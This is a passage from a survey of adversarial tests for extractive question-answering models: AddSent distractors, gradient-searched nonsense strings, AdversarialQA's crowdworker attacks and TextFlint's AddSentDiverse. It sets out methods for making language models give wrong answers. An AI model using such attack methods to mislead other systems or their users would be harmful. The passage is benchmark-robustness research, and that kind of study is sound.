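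| BERT-large | Yang and colleagues, 2019 | F1 | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| ERNIE 2.0 | Liu and colleagues, 2020 | F1 | 92.5 | not reported | 64.8 |
| BERT-large | Aspillaga and colleagues, 2020 | EM | 82.5 | 64.6 | 55.9 |
| XLNet-large | Aspillaga and colleagues, 2020 | EM | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Aspillaga and colleagues, 2020 | EM | 85.8 | 70.3 | 61.5 |

The two F1 figures for BERT-large are within a point of each other, so that result looks solid. BERT-large kept two thirds of its ordinary score under AddSent, an improvement on 2017, when BiDAF kept less than half. But although it matched the crowdworkers on ordinary questions, it still loses 30 points under AddSent and 20 when a single random sentence is added.

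Pre-training alone doesn't explain the improvement. BERT-base scores 49.9 under AddSent, only about three points more than the best model of 2017, although it is about ten points better on ordinary questions. BERT-large is ten points better than BERT-base under AddSent but only two or three points better on ordinary questions. The extra size seems to have helped far more with distractors than with ordinary questions, perhaps because scores on ordinary questions had so little room left to improve.

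KAR, a 2018 system without BERT's pre-training, matches BERT-large on AddSent and AddOneSent, although it scores only 83.5 on ordinary SQuAD. Yang and colleagues list it at 60.1 on AddSent and 72.3 on AddOneSent. One reason may be that KAR uses WordNet as a source of outside knowledge and AddSent takes its antonyms from WordNet too, so KAR has access to the relations that separate many distractors from the question. If so, part of its advantage is specific to this test.

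*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested the largest set of models, more than 100 entries from the SQuAD leaderboard. Models with higher scores on ordinary questions generally did better on both AddSent and AddOneSent, though with considerable scatter. Aspillaga and colleagues saw the same tendency among their models and took it as a hopeful sign that reading ability was improving in a balanced way. One of their examples points the other way. The question is "What company took over Edison Machine works?", the answer is General Electric, and the distractor is "Stark Industries took over Calpine Device Well." All three pretrained models answered "Stark Industries". XLNet gave that answer a probability of 43.3% and BERT 75.5%, while RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three on ordinary questions, gave it 99.9%.

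The fake answer seems to be a major reason the distractor sentences fool these models. Liu and colleagues built another test in which the added text is a copy of the passage's answer sentence with the answer deleted. This text matches the answer's surroundings as closely as possible but contains no obvious wrong answer to pick. BERT-base drops 14 points on it, from 88.4 to 74.4, compared with 38 points under AddSent. The comparison is rough because AddSent keeps the most harmful of several sentences for each question, while this test has only one.

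#### Nonsense strings and pretrained models

The strings that AddAny found in 2017 did far less damage to the newer models. When Aspillaga and colleagues reused strings from searches against BiDAF and Match-LSTM, exact match for XLNet and RoBERTa fell from about 85% to between 76% and 80%. AddCommon's strings lowered it by less than four points. Aspillaga and colleagues concluded that these attacks are very specific to the model they target.

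That is consistent with Jia and Liang's transfer results, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would resist a search aimed at them. Aspillaga and colleagues repeated AddSent's selection against each pretrained model but did not repeat AddAny's search. Liu and colleagues ran a different search using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the model's output, so it needed even more access to the model than AddAny. It found short meaningless strings that fooled BERT and ERNIE 2.0. On a passage about the phlogiston theory of combustion, one such string ended in "lighter quality", and ERNIE 2.0 gave those two words as its answer. The newer models therefore still had this weakness, even though the old strings no longer exposed it.

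#### Later checks

*Power in Numbers* (2024) runs a modified version of the 2017 experiment on ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, and finds that one added sentence halves its SQuAD performance. Much larger language models are harder to mislead, but as of 2024 more elaborate distractors could still lower their scores. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which uses questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 loses 14 F1 points when the text includes four misleading paragraphs, even though GPT-4 had helped to generate the test.

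## AdversarialQA: questions people write to defeat a model

Jia and Liang's distractor sentences are all built the same way, so they only reveal weaknesses to that kind of sentence. Bartolo and colleagues instead had crowdworkers write questions to defeat a trained model, and showed them after each attempt whether they had succeeded. The passages are unaltered SQuAD passages, so an added sentence can't explain a model's failure.

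### How a question gets into the set

A worker reads a passage *p*, writes a question *q* and highlights the answer, $a_h$, in the passage. The model *f* then receives the passage and the question and returns its own answer. A program computes the F1 between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. Otherwise the worker wins and the question goes into the set:

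$$D_f = \{(p, q, a_h) : F_1(a_h, f(p,q)) \le 0.4\}$$

The threshold allows for small differences in where an answer starts and ends. If the worker marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the F1 is 0.8, so the model's answer counts as correct.

But word overlap can be equally high whether the difference between two answers is harmless or important. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) wrote 100 questions against a later model under the same rule. One was "What was Eric Fellner working on?" The answer was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the film itself. Once the scorer drops the article from "A sequel", this pair also has an F1 of 0.8, so no threshold would separate it from the New York pair. The researchers judged that the program had wrongly marked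 the model correct on 10 of the 100 questions, mainly because of this rule.

A set built this way contains few questions that the model in the loop almost answered correctly. In the finished AdversarialQA sets, that model's wrong answers average only 5 or 6 F1 against the workers' answers, so most of them probably share no words with the right answer.

Bartolo and colleagues told workers to avoid reusing words from the passage, to ask only questions with one valid answer, and not to ask about the structure of the text, such as its title. Each task paid two dollars for up to five questions that defeated the model. Of the 1,386 people who completed a training exercise, 752 qualified. The researchers then read samples of each worker's questions and threw out all the work of 99 people who fell below their standard.

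They ran the procedure three times, each time with a different model trained on SQuAD:

- BiDAF is a recurrent network, which reads text one word after another, and it had no large-scale pre-training.
- BERT-large is a pre-trained transformer, a network that relates all the words of a text to each other directly.
- RoBERTa-large has nearly the same design as BERT-large but had longer pre-training on more text.

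Each run produced one of the three 12,000-question sets. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of their attempts and BERT on 47.1%. They beat RoBERTa on 44.0%, even though it had scored 93.6 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions.

### Checking that people can answer the questions

Some of those wins came from the worker's mistakes. If a worker highlights the wrong answer, or asks a question with two good answers, the model's answer will often differ from the worker's and the question will be accepted. The rule therefore raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions submitted are faulty, the model disagrees with the worker on all 5, and 44 of the 100 are accepted. Faulty questions then make up about 11% of the accepted set, up from 5% of those submitted.

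To remove unanswerable questions, Bartolo and colleagues kept a development or test question only if at least one of three other workers gave the same answer as its writer. This removed about 12% of the questions written against BiDAF, 15% of those against BERT and 17% of those against RoBERTa. They also dropped all data from any worker whose questions were answerable less than half the time. They did not check the training questions individually in this way.

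Requiring one match in three is lenient, because a question stays in even if two of the three readers disagree with its author. It can also be too strict, because the check removes a fair but difficult question if all three readers get it wrong. Bartolo and colleagues accept this loss because they wanted the three sets to be comparable. Without the check, a set built against a stronger model would have contained more unanswerable questions.

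They estimated human performance by picking one validator's answer at random for each remaining question and comparing it with the original.

| Set | Questions that passed the check | Human EM, test | Human F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 88.0% | 62.6 | 78.5 |
| $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 85.4% | 63.9 | 76.9 |
| $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 82.6% | 58.7 | 73.7 |

People's F1 scores fall as the model the questions were written to defeat gets stronger. The trend is less clear in exact match, where people scored slightly higher on the BERT set than on the BiDAF set.

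These scores are well below the 86.8 F1 that Rajpurkar and colleagues measured for people on SQuAD, but the gap overstates how much harder the new questions are. SQuAD's human score uses the best match among several reference answers, while each question here has only one. When Bartolo and colleagues tested RoBERTa on half of the SQuAD questions with only the most common answer to each, its score fell from 93.6 to 86.3. On the other hand, the answerability check raised the human scores on the new questions by removing those that every validator got wrong.

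### What the questions demand

Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each set and labelled the reasoning each one needs, with up to three labels per question. The passage states the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions more often rephrase the passage, require outside knowledge or need several steps of inference. Questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of inference become more common as the model in the loop gets stronger.

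One passage mentions that the painter Tamara de Lempicka married a lawyer called Tadeusz Lempicki, and then that she represented the Art Deco style better than anyone else. The question is "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" A reader has to identify the artist before looking for the marriage. Another passage names four actors in the film *Stormy Monday*, and the question is which musician was in it. The answer is Sting, but the passage doesn't mention that he is a musician.

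The Sting question shows why a low score on AdversarialQA is harder to interpret than a low score on AddOneSent. A model could understand every word of that passage and still fail because it lacks information about who Sting is. AddOneSent doesn't have this ambiguity because it only adds a sentence to the passage.

The workers' questions also have less of the word matching that helps models on SQuAD. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF set and 2.0 in the RoBERTa set. Jia and Liang had found that when this run is long, models tend to still answer correctly after a distractor is added, so both tests suggest that models rely on matching words. Compared with SQuAD, fewer answers are dates, names or numbers, and more are longer phrases.

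Some differences between the three sets reflect the model that workers were trying to defeat. Comparisons, such as which of two people was elected earlier, make up 11% of the sampled questions in the BiDAF set but only 1% in the BERT set and 3% in the RoBERTa set. BiDAF is probably worse at comparisons, so workers who faced it had more reason to write them. The difference between 1% and 3% is too small to be meaningful with samples of only 100 questions.

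### How much of the difficulty comes from the model in the loop

Different workers wrote SQuAD's questions years earlier, so the comparison with SQuAD can't isolate the effect of writing questions against a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised experiment to isolate that effect in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They gave the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages to three groups of workers and asked them to write five questions on each. One group earned a bonus for every question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for every question that fooled ELECTRA, a different pre-trained model, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

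Unlike AdversarialQA, the design also separates how people write when trying to fool a model from which of their questions succeed. Kaushik and colleagues compared the questions that fooled BERT with a random sample of everything the BERT group had written. The counts below come from development sets of 1,130 questions each. The F1 scores come from separate test questions, and both models were trained on the same 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries.

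| Questions | Start with "what" | Start with "when" | BERT's F1 | RoBERTa's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 416 | 148 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 492 | 103 | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 587 | 50 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

People who could see BERT's answers wrote fewer "when" questions, probably because they noticed that BERT was good at dates, and the ones they did write were less likely to defeat it. The random sample from the BERT group also had more questions that need numerical reasoning, 18 in 100 compared with 7 in 100 for the group without a model. The ELECTRA group did not show this increase, so it may be a response to BERT or just chance.

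The scores suggest that trying to fool a model makes questions only slightly harder on average. BERT loses about 4 points between the first two rows and another 28 when only the questions it failed are kept. Its last score is low by construction, but RoBERTa's score falls just as much, even though RoBERTa wasn't used to select the questions. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping only the questions BERT failed, not from people becoming skilled at writing hard ones. Bartolo's workers may have been more persistent than Kaushik's, since they earned nothing for a question the model answered correctly, while Kaushik's got a base payment either way.

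The incentive can also produce odd questions. A few of Kaushik's workers broke the rules and asked about the passage as a piece of text, such as by asking for a number one digit less than the largest number in it. Validation removed most of these questions, but some remained. Romero Diaz and colleagues felt that many of their own successful questions were unnatural. One tactic was to ask for the "full location" of a story, because the model tended to give short answers.

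### Retraining the model that the questions defeated

The model in the loop scores 0 EM on its own set because Bartolo and colleagues discarded every question it answered correctly. To find out how much of this failure was specific to the trained copy that the workers faced, they retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

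| Model and development set | Original copy, EM | Retrained copies, mean EM | Retrained copies, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF on $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | 0.0 | 10.7 | 20.4 |
| BERT on $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | 0.0 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| RoBERTa on $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ | 0.0 | 15.7 | 25.8 |

The retrained BERT copies are no better at reading than the original, but they answer about a fifth of the questions that had defeated it. This is a selection effect. Let π(*q*) be the chance that a newly trained copy answers question *q* correctly. The question enters the set only if the first copy gets it wrong, which has probability 1 − π(*q*). Treating every answer as simply right or wrong, the expected score of a second copy on the set is

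$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(q)\,(1-\pi(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[1-\pi(q)\big]}$$

where the averages run over all the questions that workers tried. This is zero only if every copy agrees on every question.

Suppose workers try 100 questions. Every copy of the model gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. The first copy fails the 30 hard questions and about 15 of the even-chance ones, and these 45 questions form the set. A second copy will get about half of those 15 right and score about 17% on the set, while the first scores 0. Both would score about 55% on all 100 questions.

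So the original copy's score of 0 measures nothing, and comparing another model with it is misleading. The retrained scores are a more sensible baseline. A new model that scores 15 or 20 EM on the BERT set does no better than BERT trained with a different random seed. Around 80% of the questions chosen to defeat BERT still defeat a retrained copy, so their difficulty isn't just luck.

AddSent avoids this problem by choosing the worst distractor again for each model, which takes little compute because the search covers only five sentences. Repeating AdversarialQA for a new model means paying people to write thousands of new questions, and the original three sets cost about $27,000. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models in the loop together, so that a set depends less on the quirks of one copy of a model.

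### Whether such a test is fair to the model it was built against

A similar problem arises when comparing different models, and retraining doesn't fix it. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples on which a current model fails can favor models that differ from it but are no better. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. On a test of the 100 questions model A got wrong, A scores 0 and model B scores about 90%. A test made from B's errors would reverse the result.

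The test leaves out most questions that the old model could answer, so it misses most of the errors that only a new model would make. Bowman and Dahl worry about how this affects research, because a team could climb the ranking by making its model fail on different questions from the old one, for example by pre-training it on text that the old model never saw.

They also argue that a test of reading should cover everything reading requires, including what current models already do well, and that a test made from failures leaves much of that out. In Kaushik's experiment, for example, "when" questions make up 13% of the questions people wrote without a model but only 4% of those that fooled BERT, so a new model that was bad at dates would lose few points on a test made from the latter.

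How much this matters for AdversarialQA depends on how much real models' errors overlap. Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of BERT and RoBERTa only on SQuAD, then tested them on all three sets. The SQuAD column uses one reference answer per question.

| F1 on test questions | SQuAD | $D_{\text{BiDAF}}$ | $D_{\text{BERT}}$ | $D_{\text{RoBERTa}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
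| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | not reported | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The BiDAF questions were written to defeat a third model, so they favor neither BERT nor RoBERTa, and RoBERTa leads on them by about 4 points. Its lead grows to almost 8 on the questions written against BERT, but BERT leads by 2 on the questions written against RoBERTa. With 1,000 test questions, that 2-point lead could be noise, but the 10-point swing between the last two sets is not. Someone who had only one of these sets could easily misjudge which model reads better.

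BERT's penalty on the questions written to defeat it may be even larger. In the retraining experiment, new copies of BERT averaged 29.4 F1 on the same test questions rather than 35.9, and Bartolo and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The penalty is still small compared with the overall drop. RoBERTa had no part in selecting the questions written against BERT, yet it loses more than 40 points on them. BiDAF does slightly better on its own set than on the other two, because the questions that defeat stronger models are also harder for it. The objection is therefore serious for rankings of models with similar ability, but much less so for the finding that all three models fail on questions most people can answer.

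Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, reached a similar conclusion after testing a wider range of models on AdversarialQA. All the models' scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger, and better models generally stayed ahead. Scores seemed to fall somewhat more for the model in the loop than for the others. However, only two models in this comparison, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, were both used in the loop and tested, and Phang and colleagues say that this is too few to draw strong conclusions.

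Their firmer evidence concerns a different method, adversarial filtering, in which an algorithm removes the examples in an existing dataset that look easy for a given model. They tested 18 models on four datasets, none of them for extractive reading comprehension, and found that a model usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter used that model. The order of the other models was also unstable. On the two datasets where they could check, stronger filters also kept more of the examples on which the original annotators had disagreed.

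AdversarialQA may not distort rankings as badly. Its adversaries were weaker than the strongest filters, which caused the worst distortions, and people wrote and checked its questions. But it shows a milder form of the same pattern in human agreement, since fewer questions passed the answerability check as the model in the loop got stronger.

### The case for the method

Bartolo and colleagues see the method as most useful for mature datasets such as SQuAD, where models already match or exceed human scores. Adversarial questions show what those models still get wrong, which more questions of the ordinary kind would do little to reveal. DROP and Quoref, two earlier datasets built with a model in the loop, limited workers to certain answer types or to one known weakness. AdversarialQA let workers attack the model in any way they could find, which made the questions more varied. Bartolo and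 colleagues also note that SQuAD is an extreme case of their method, in which the model in the loop gets every question wrong and so every question is kept.

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynabench* that if people are going to rely on a system in critical settings, its worst behaviour matters more than its average behaviour, and that ordinary held-out questions measure only the average. Their platform, also called Dynabench, collects adversarial questions in rounds, and AdversarialQA was the first round for question answering. The next round used a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the first round's questions.

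The two sides have partly different goals. Bowman and Dahl want a score that is good evidence of which system reads better, and a collection of one model's failures isn't suited to that. Kiela and colleagues want to find failures and train models to avoid them, which doesn't require a fair ranking. Problems arise when researchers use the same dataset for both purposes.

Kiela and colleagues partly address fairness. For another Dynabench task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they put two models with different designs in the loop so that the data would be less closely tied to either one. The second question-answering round still used only RoBERTa. According to Romero Diaz and colleagues, Kiela and colleagues also accept that the data may depend too heavily on the model in the loop, and they suggest mixing in ordinary questions. Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating many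 different models and never judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model its questions were written to defeat.

As an acceptable use of adversarial writing, Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition to see how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each of several systems. Dynabench similarly measures a model's error rate when people are trying to fool it. Each system is then tested on questions aimed at it, so nobody has to reuse questions chosen for another model.

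The success rates of Bartolo's workers are a rough version of this. Multiplying them by the share of questions that passed the answerability check gives the share of attempts that produced a valid question that the model got wrong, which is about 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa. These rates put the three models in the same order as their standard SQuAD scores. However, the gap between BERT and RoBERTa is small, and workers were not assigned to models at random, so it is weak evidence that RoBERTa is harder to fool.

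### Whether an adversarial set still separates people from models

A set of one model's failures can also go out of date as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a way to measure this, called AdvScore. It rests on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For question *j*, the score is

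$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

where $\mu_j$ is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the same chance for a skilled model. The term $\delta_j$ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, so an ambiguous question counts for less. The term $\kappa_j$ is higher for questions that distinguish well between strong and weak test-takers. A negative score means that models do better than people.

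Sung and colleagues applied this to four datasets, using answers from people and from ten models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Two had negative scores from 2022 onwards. The score of a third, a set of trivia questions that had been the most adversarial in 2020, fell sharply over the next four years. The fourth, their own AdvQA, held up best. Despite its name, it is unrelated to AdversarialQA, which they did not test.

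AdversarialQA had also begun to get easier for newer models by the time it came out. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, only about 4 points below people. On the questions written to defeat RoBERTa, it scored 52.7, 21 points below people.

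## TextFlint's AddSentDiverse: a distractor placed before the answer

TextFlint uses a program to alter an existing test set by fixed rules, so it needs no paid workers, while AdversarialQA needed hundreds. This makes its tests cheap to repeat on new data, but no person checks whether each altered example still has the same answer. The lack of checking matters most for AddSentDiverse, a rule that inserts a distractor sentence just before the sentence containing the answer. AddSentDiverse cuts the average F1 of ten models from 83 to 33, a bigger drop than Jia and Liang's crowd-checked sentences cause, but flaws in the test probably account for some of that drop.

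Gui and colleagues designed TextFlint for twelve language tasks, from sentiment analysis to Chinese word segmentation. It has 20 general transformations, such as adding typing errors, and 60 written for particular tasks. It also has 16 attack recipes, which, unlike the transformations, query the model and use its prediction scores to search for a change that causes an error. The reading comprehension results here come only from transformations.

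Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations on 95 models, and performance dropped a lot for almost all of them. They conclude in their preprint that most of the models are "almost unusable in real scenarios", but in the conference version they say only that the robustness of most models needs to improve. The milder wording is easier to defend, at least for AddSentDiverse, because few real passages contain sentences like the ones it adds.

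Gui and colleagues justify AddSentDiverse with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, a rule of conversation against saying things that are false or unsupported. People sometimes break this rule and listeners still work out what they mean, so AddSentDiverse tests whether models can cope too. The analogy is loose because a sentence about a different team or year can be true and still irrelevant. If the added sentence does contradict the passage, a reader can't know which to believe.

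### What TextFlint kept from Wang and Bansal

Wang and Bansal wrote the original AddSentDiverse in 2018 to produce training data with less predictable distractors than AddSent's. Their version puts the distractor at a random place in the passage, which hardly changes where the answer sentence usually falls. It also draws each fake answer at random from SQuAD's real answers of the same type, so if the real answer is a person, the fake one could be almost any person in the training data.

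TextFlint uses the name, but its published code has neither feature. It always tries to place the distractor just before the answer sentence. Its fake answers, such as "Chicago" for a place, come from a fixed list in *MRC Sample Class*. According to its opening comment, this file of helper code borrows heavily from Jia and Liang's program.

TextFlint's AddSentDiverse is therefore close to AddSent, but it inserts the distractor in a different place and uses no crowdworkers. This description is less certain for the 2021 results, which may have come from a different version of the code than the published one.

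The fixed insertion point also brings back the kind of regularity that Wang and Bansal wanted to remove. If the distractor always comes just before the answer, a model trained on such passages could learn to find the odd sentence and look for the answer in the next one. This shortcut isn't a concern if the model wasn't trained on the distractors.

### How the code builds a distractor

The TextFlint documentation illustrates the rule with the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The distractor is "The UNICEF team of Kew Gardens represented the UNICEF at Champ Bowl 40."

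For each word in the question, the code tries several kinds of replacement in a fixed order and takes the first one that is not already in the question. It starts with a few handwritten swaps, such as "largest" for "smallest" and "Trevor" for "Peyton". It then tries the WordNet antonyms and GloVe neighbours that AddSent uses, and finally stock names for people, places and organisations. About 30 words are exempt.

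| Word in the question | Word in the distractor | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| NFL | UNICEF | Stock name for an abbreviated organisation |
| team | team | No replacement rule applies |
| AFC | UNICEF | Stock name for an abbreviated organisation |
| Super | Champ | Nearby word in GloVe |
| Bowl | Bowl | On the list of exempt words |
| 50 | 40 | Nearby number in GloVe |

As in AddSent, the fake answer depends on the type of the real one. For example, "Denver Broncos" ends in a plural proper noun, so its fake answer is "Kew Gardens". If no rule fits the real answer, the fake answer is "aliens".

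Jia and Liang's rules then turn "Which team represented" into "The team of Kew Gardens represented". The code inserts the finished distractor before the sentence that contains the first reference answer, or one sentence earlier if the answer is the first word of its sentence. If the answer is in the opening sentence, the distractor comes first in the passage.

TextFlint's version lacks one of AddSent's safeguards. AddSent returns the original example if it can't find a word to change, because a statement made from an unchanged question would answer that question. TextFlint's code records which words it changed but doesn't check that record before building the statement.

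Suppose a passage describes a treaty and the question is "Where was the treaty signed?" The question contains no name or number, and "treaty" has no obvious antonym, so the code would probably leave every word unchanged. If the answer is a place, the distractor would be "The treaty was signed in Chicago," which gives the passage a second answer that the test marks as wrong.

### Scores of ten models

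Gui and colleagues ran ten models on an altered version of SQuAD's development set, which they label SQuAD 1.0.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.45 | 26.07 | 51.4 |
| BiDAF+ | 78.21 | 26.60 | 51.6 |
| DrQA | 79.62 | 40.56 | 39.1 |
| R-Net | 79.83 | 30.63 | 49.2 |
| FusionNet | 81.28 | 39.33 | 42.0 |
| QANet | 79.32 | 22.09 | 57.2 |
| BERT | 87.09 | 32.47 | 54.6 |
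| ALBERT-V2 | 91.27 | 40.45 | 50.8 |
| XLNet | 89.50 | 37.48 | 52.0 |
| DistilBERT | 87.10 | 29.60 | 57.5 |
| Average | 83.07 | 32.53 | 50.5 |

The last four models had large-scale pre-training, which helps much less here than on ordinary questions. They lead the other six by more than 9 points on average before the distractor is added, but by only about 4 afterwards. DrQA, which dates from 2017, matches ALBERT's score afterwards.

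Average exact match falls 46 points, from 74.63 to 28.25, while average F1 falls 51. Errors in where an answer starts or ends would have lowered exact match more than F1, so the incorrect answers seem to come from the wrong part of the passage, as they did under AddSent. This is an inference from the two averages, because Gui and colleagues don't report how often models chose the fake answer.

### Why one automatic sentence does so much damage

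Jia and Liang report 34.3 F1 for a single BiDAF model under AddSent, which picks the most harmful of several sentences. AddSentDiverse doesn't choose among sentences, yet it reduces BiDAF's F1 to 26.1.

#### Scoring only the altered examples

Much of the explanation is that AddSent's average includes some unaltered examples, while TextFlint's code drops any example it can't alter.

TextFlint's "before" scores are consistent with this. BERT's score before the change is 87.09 for AddSentDiverse, 87.13 for a rule that rewords the passage and 87.68 for one that moves a sentence. These scores would be identical if each rule covered the whole development set.

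The size of the effect on AddSent can be estimated. Suppose that 787 of the 1,000 sampled questions got a distractor, as the size of the published file suggests, and that BiDAF scores its usual 75.5 on the other 213. Its score *x* on the altered questions then satisfies

$$0.787\,x + 0.213 \times 75.5 = 34.3$$

which gives about 23. BiDAF might do better or worse than usual on the unaltered questions, but any score from 65 to 85 on them puts *x* between 21 and 26. Counted TextFlint's way, then, AddSent is at least as damaging to BiDAF as AddSentDiverse, and the apparent reversal disappears.

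The same correction narrows the gap for other models but doesn't close it. Wang and Bansal cite 51.4 for FusionNet under AddSent, and Liu and colleagues measured 49.9 for BERT-base.

| Model | AddSent F1, as reported | AddSent F1, altered questions only (estimate) | AddSentDiverse F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 34.3 | 23 | 26.1 |
| FusionNet | 51.4 | 43 | 39.3 |
| BERT | 49.9 | 39 | 32.5 |

Only the BiDAF row compares versions that are clearly similar. Gui and colleagues don't give the size of their BERT model, and the FusionNet score under AddSent may come from an ensemble.

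QANet's scores under AddSent and AddSentDiverse may differ partly because different versions of the model were tested. *QANet* (2018) reports that the model matches the Mnemonic Reader, the best of Jia and Liang's sixteen models, which scored about 46 under AddSent. Under AddSentDiverse, QANet scores 22.1, the lowest of ten models. The developers' copy scored 84.6 F1 on the SQuAD test set, and they suspected that noise in its training data had made it more robust. TextFlint's copy scores 79.3 on ordinary questions, so it may be a weaker version.

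AddOneSent is the fairer comparison for a single distractor. BiDAF scores 45.7 on it, or about 38 after the same correction. The corrected score is still 12 points above BiDAF's score under AddSentDiverse, so something about TextFlint's sentences, or where it puts them, makes them more harmful than a typical approved one.

#### Fake answers

Varied fake answers are an unlikely cause, because the published code doesn't vary them. Even if the 2021 version did, Wang and Bansal's results suggest that the change would make little difference to a model without adversarial training. When they put the distractor at the start of the passage, an extended BiDAF scored 41.5 F1 with the usual fake answers and 42.0 with a different set.

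#### Position

The same model scored 42.5 with the distractor at the end and 40.5 with it at a random place. A distractor is therefore about equally harmful at either end of the passage. Another TextFlint rule, which moves a sentence that doesn't contain the answer to the start or end, also lowers models' scores by only about a point on average.

Neither result isolates the slot that AddSentDiverse uses. In a passage of five sentences, a distractor placed at random lands just before the answer about one time in six. If a distractor there lowered the model's score by nine points more than one anywhere else, the average score for random placement would be only 1.5 points lower as a result. Wang and Bansal found a difference of about that size, so their experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect.

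There is also a reason to expect one, since a distractor in the middle of a passage can separate a pronoun from its noun. In Jia and Liang's Super Bowl passage, one sentence names Peyton Manning and the next begins "He is also the oldest quarterback ever". If a question asked how old Manning was, which the second sentence answers, TextFlint would put a sentence about some "Trevor" between the two, and "He" would then seem to refer to Trevor. That could mislead a careful person too, so some of the harm from this position may come from making the example invalid.

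#### No crowdworkers

TextFlint keeps whatever its rules produce, whereas crowdworkers corrected and filtered Jia and Liang's sentences. It is unclear whether bad grammar makes a distractor more or less harmful. But distractors that actually answer the question should lower scores, because a model that picks the fake answer is marked wrong even though the passage supports that answer.

This could explain at most about 8 of the 12 points. In the extreme case, TextFlint would alter all the questions that AddSent left alone, and BiDAF would score zero on all of them. With BiDAF at 38 on the other 78.7%, its average would be 0.787 × 38, or about 30. The true effect is probably smaller, because TextFlint drops some of the questions that AddSent left alone, and BiDAF would still get some of the ones it keeps right.

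The published scores can't separate the effect of the missing crowd filter from the effect of the distractor's position. Two more tests could separate them, one with TextFlint's sentences at the end of the passage and one with Jia and Liang's crowd-approved sentences just before the answer. If the approved sentences lowered scores as much there as TextFlint's do, position would be the main cause. Until someone runs these tests, a score of 26 on AddSentDiverse is weaker evidence of careless reading than the same score on AddOneSent would be.

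### What TextFlint's human ratings cover

For each transformation in each task, Gui and colleagues sampled 100 pairs of original and altered texts. Three native English speakers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each text from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for plausibility, which means that the text is reasonable and reads as if a native speaker wrote it.

Across all transformations and tasks, average grammaticality fell from 3.947 to 3.825 and average plausibility from 3.847 to 3.792. These averages combine very different changes, from a swapped synonym to a page of scanning errors, so they are weak evidence about any one transformation. Neither version of the paper includes ratings for AddSentDiverse. Gui and colleagues refer readers to the project's website for the tasks they left out.

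The ratings are also fairly noisy. People rated some altered texts higher than the originals. For example, plausibility rose from 3.34 to 3.56 after a rule replaced names with rarer ones. The conference version gives 0.48 as the largest fall in plausibility for any transformation, but its table includes a fall of 0.60 for a rule that joins unrelated texts.

Reading comprehension passages are an especially hard case for this method. The original passages scored 3.3 to 3.5 for plausibility, the lowest of the tasks Gui and colleagues compare. They attribute this to the passages being long and full of proper nouns and specialist knowledge. One strange sentence in a long passage may not change the overall rating much.

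TextFlint's automatic quality checks have a similar limitation. They measure how predictable the text is to a language model, how many words have changed, how many edits separate the text from the original, and how similar the two are in wording and meaning. A passage with one added sentence would score well on most of these measures, whatever that sentence says.

Neither the ratings nor the automatic checks test whether people still give the stored answer. Jia and Liang tested this by having three workers answer each question. TextFlint also used three people per text, so the same test would have needed about as many workers. AddSentDiverse has no comparable human score.

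Such ratings can even be higher for the worse distractor. "The treaty was signed in Chicago" is grammatical and sounds natural, so it would probably score higher than the sentence about UNICEF and Kew Gardens. But it gives the reader a second answer to choose from, while the Kew Gardens sentence leaves the right answer intact.

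## TextFlint's rewording and reordering tests: PerturbAnswer, PerturbQuestion and ModifyPos

AddSentDiverse adds a claim to the passage, while TextFlint's other three rules for reading comprehension should leave the facts unchanged. PerturbAnswer rewords the sentence that contains the answer, PerturbQuestion rewords the question, and ModifyPos moves a sentence. These rules test for oversensitivity only if their changes preserve the meaning.

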